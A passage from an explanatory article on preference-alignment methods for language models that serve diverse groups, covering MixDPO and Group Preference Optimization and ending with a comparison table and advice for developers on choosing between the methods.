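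PRISM records raters' age, gender, education and employment, so Imai and colleagues could compare the models' results across these groups. With DPO, education groups that supplied fewer comparisons tended to have lower margins. MixDPO raised the average margin, whether subgroups or individual comparisons were weighted equally. However, these margins are raw differences in log-probability, so a lower average β could also widen them.

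The learned spread of β was generally wider on PRISM and Community Alignment than on HH-RLHF. Imai and colleagues propose this spread as a measure of how varied a dataset's preferences are, but careless rating could also widen it. Training takes only 2% longer than DPO with the log-normal version and about 10% longer with the gamma version.

### Predicting a new group's preferences from a few examples

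Group Preference Optimization, by Zhao, Dang and Grover, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate, smaller network to predict how much a group will like a response. Despite its similar name, it does not use a DPO loss.

The frozen language model first turns each question and answer into a vector. Training then takes one group at a time, splits its scored answers at random into examples and test items, and adjusts the network to predict the test items' scores from the examples. After training on many groups, the network can predict a new group's remaining scores from a handful of examples without further training. A developer could use these predictions as rewards for PPO or to choose the best of several responses.

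The researchers tested the predictions on multiple-choice surveys covering 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries. They trained the network on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest, using 15 examples per group with Alpaca 7B and 20 with Llama 2 13B. The network predicted the distributions of answers better than the next best method, by 7.1% for the American groups and 8.4% for the countries. For the American groups, that method was a language model fine-tuned to learn from examples in its prompt, which took about 4.7 times as long to train.

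A separate reward model for each group, trained on the same few examples, did worse than SFT. Zhao, Dang and Grover suspect overfitting. In theory, reward models may suit small groups because they need fewer pairs than DPO, but 15 or 20 examples are still too few without other groups' data.

The method also needs more data than "a few examples" suggests. Each score is the percentage of a group that chose an answer, so each example summarises many people's responses. The network must also first learn from surveys of other groups. The method did work with individuals, using about 12 answers from each person to predict another 18. The researchers did not test it on long responses, which they name as a limitation.

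### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the six methods. The effects it lists for small groups and for the majority are based partly on the trials and partly on inferences from how each method works.

| Method | Data needed | Models stored | Service to small groups | Cost to the majority | Groups in the trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Robust Preference Optimisation | Pairs with group labels | One, told the user's group | Raises their weight if their loss is high | Possible; χ can limit it | Artificial groups; pairs built from survey percentages |
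| MaxMin-RLHF | Judgements sorted by group | One policy, plus a reward model per group in training | Raises the lowest group's reward | Possible if preferences conflict | Artificial preferences in the small test |
| EM-DPO | Judgements linked to raters, or three-way choices | One per type, or one after merging | Can give them their own model if it finds them | From a 3.2-point loss to a 1.3-point gain for the largest group | All simulated |
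| Group Distributional Preference Optimisation | Shares of the group holding each belief, and responses for each | One per group | Minority views appear in proportion | Gets its preferred answer less often | Dialogues built from survey percentages; real film reviews |
| MixDPO | Ordinary pairs | One | Does not target them | None clear for log-normal; large overall losses for gamma on HH-RLHF | Real raters |
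| Group Preference Optimization | Scored answers from other groups and a few from the new one | One language model and a small predictor | Lets them borrow from other groups | None, since the language model stays the same | Real survey respondents |

Only the MixDPO trials used people's choices between a language model's responses, and even there a language model scored the results. The survey-based trials derived preferences from real survey percentages, but nobody in Pakistan or Japan compared the responses. EM-DPO was tested on simulated raters who fell neatly into a few types, which gave it an advantage it would not have with real users. Most of the trials used models with under 3 billion parameters, and none compared several of these methods on the same data.

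A developer who has group labels should probably start with the simplest correction, which is to weight each pair by the inverse of its group's size. Group Robust Preference Optimisation is probably the next step if one group still has a high loss that more training could reduce. Comparing that group's loss with that of a model trained only on the group would show whether there is room for improvement.

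When raters' groups aren't labelled, the most useful preparation is to link each rater's judgements with an anonymous number before training, and sometimes to offer raters three replies instead of two. This would let a community look for hidden groups later. But the linked choices can reveal a person's politics or beliefs, so members should know about the link before they take part.
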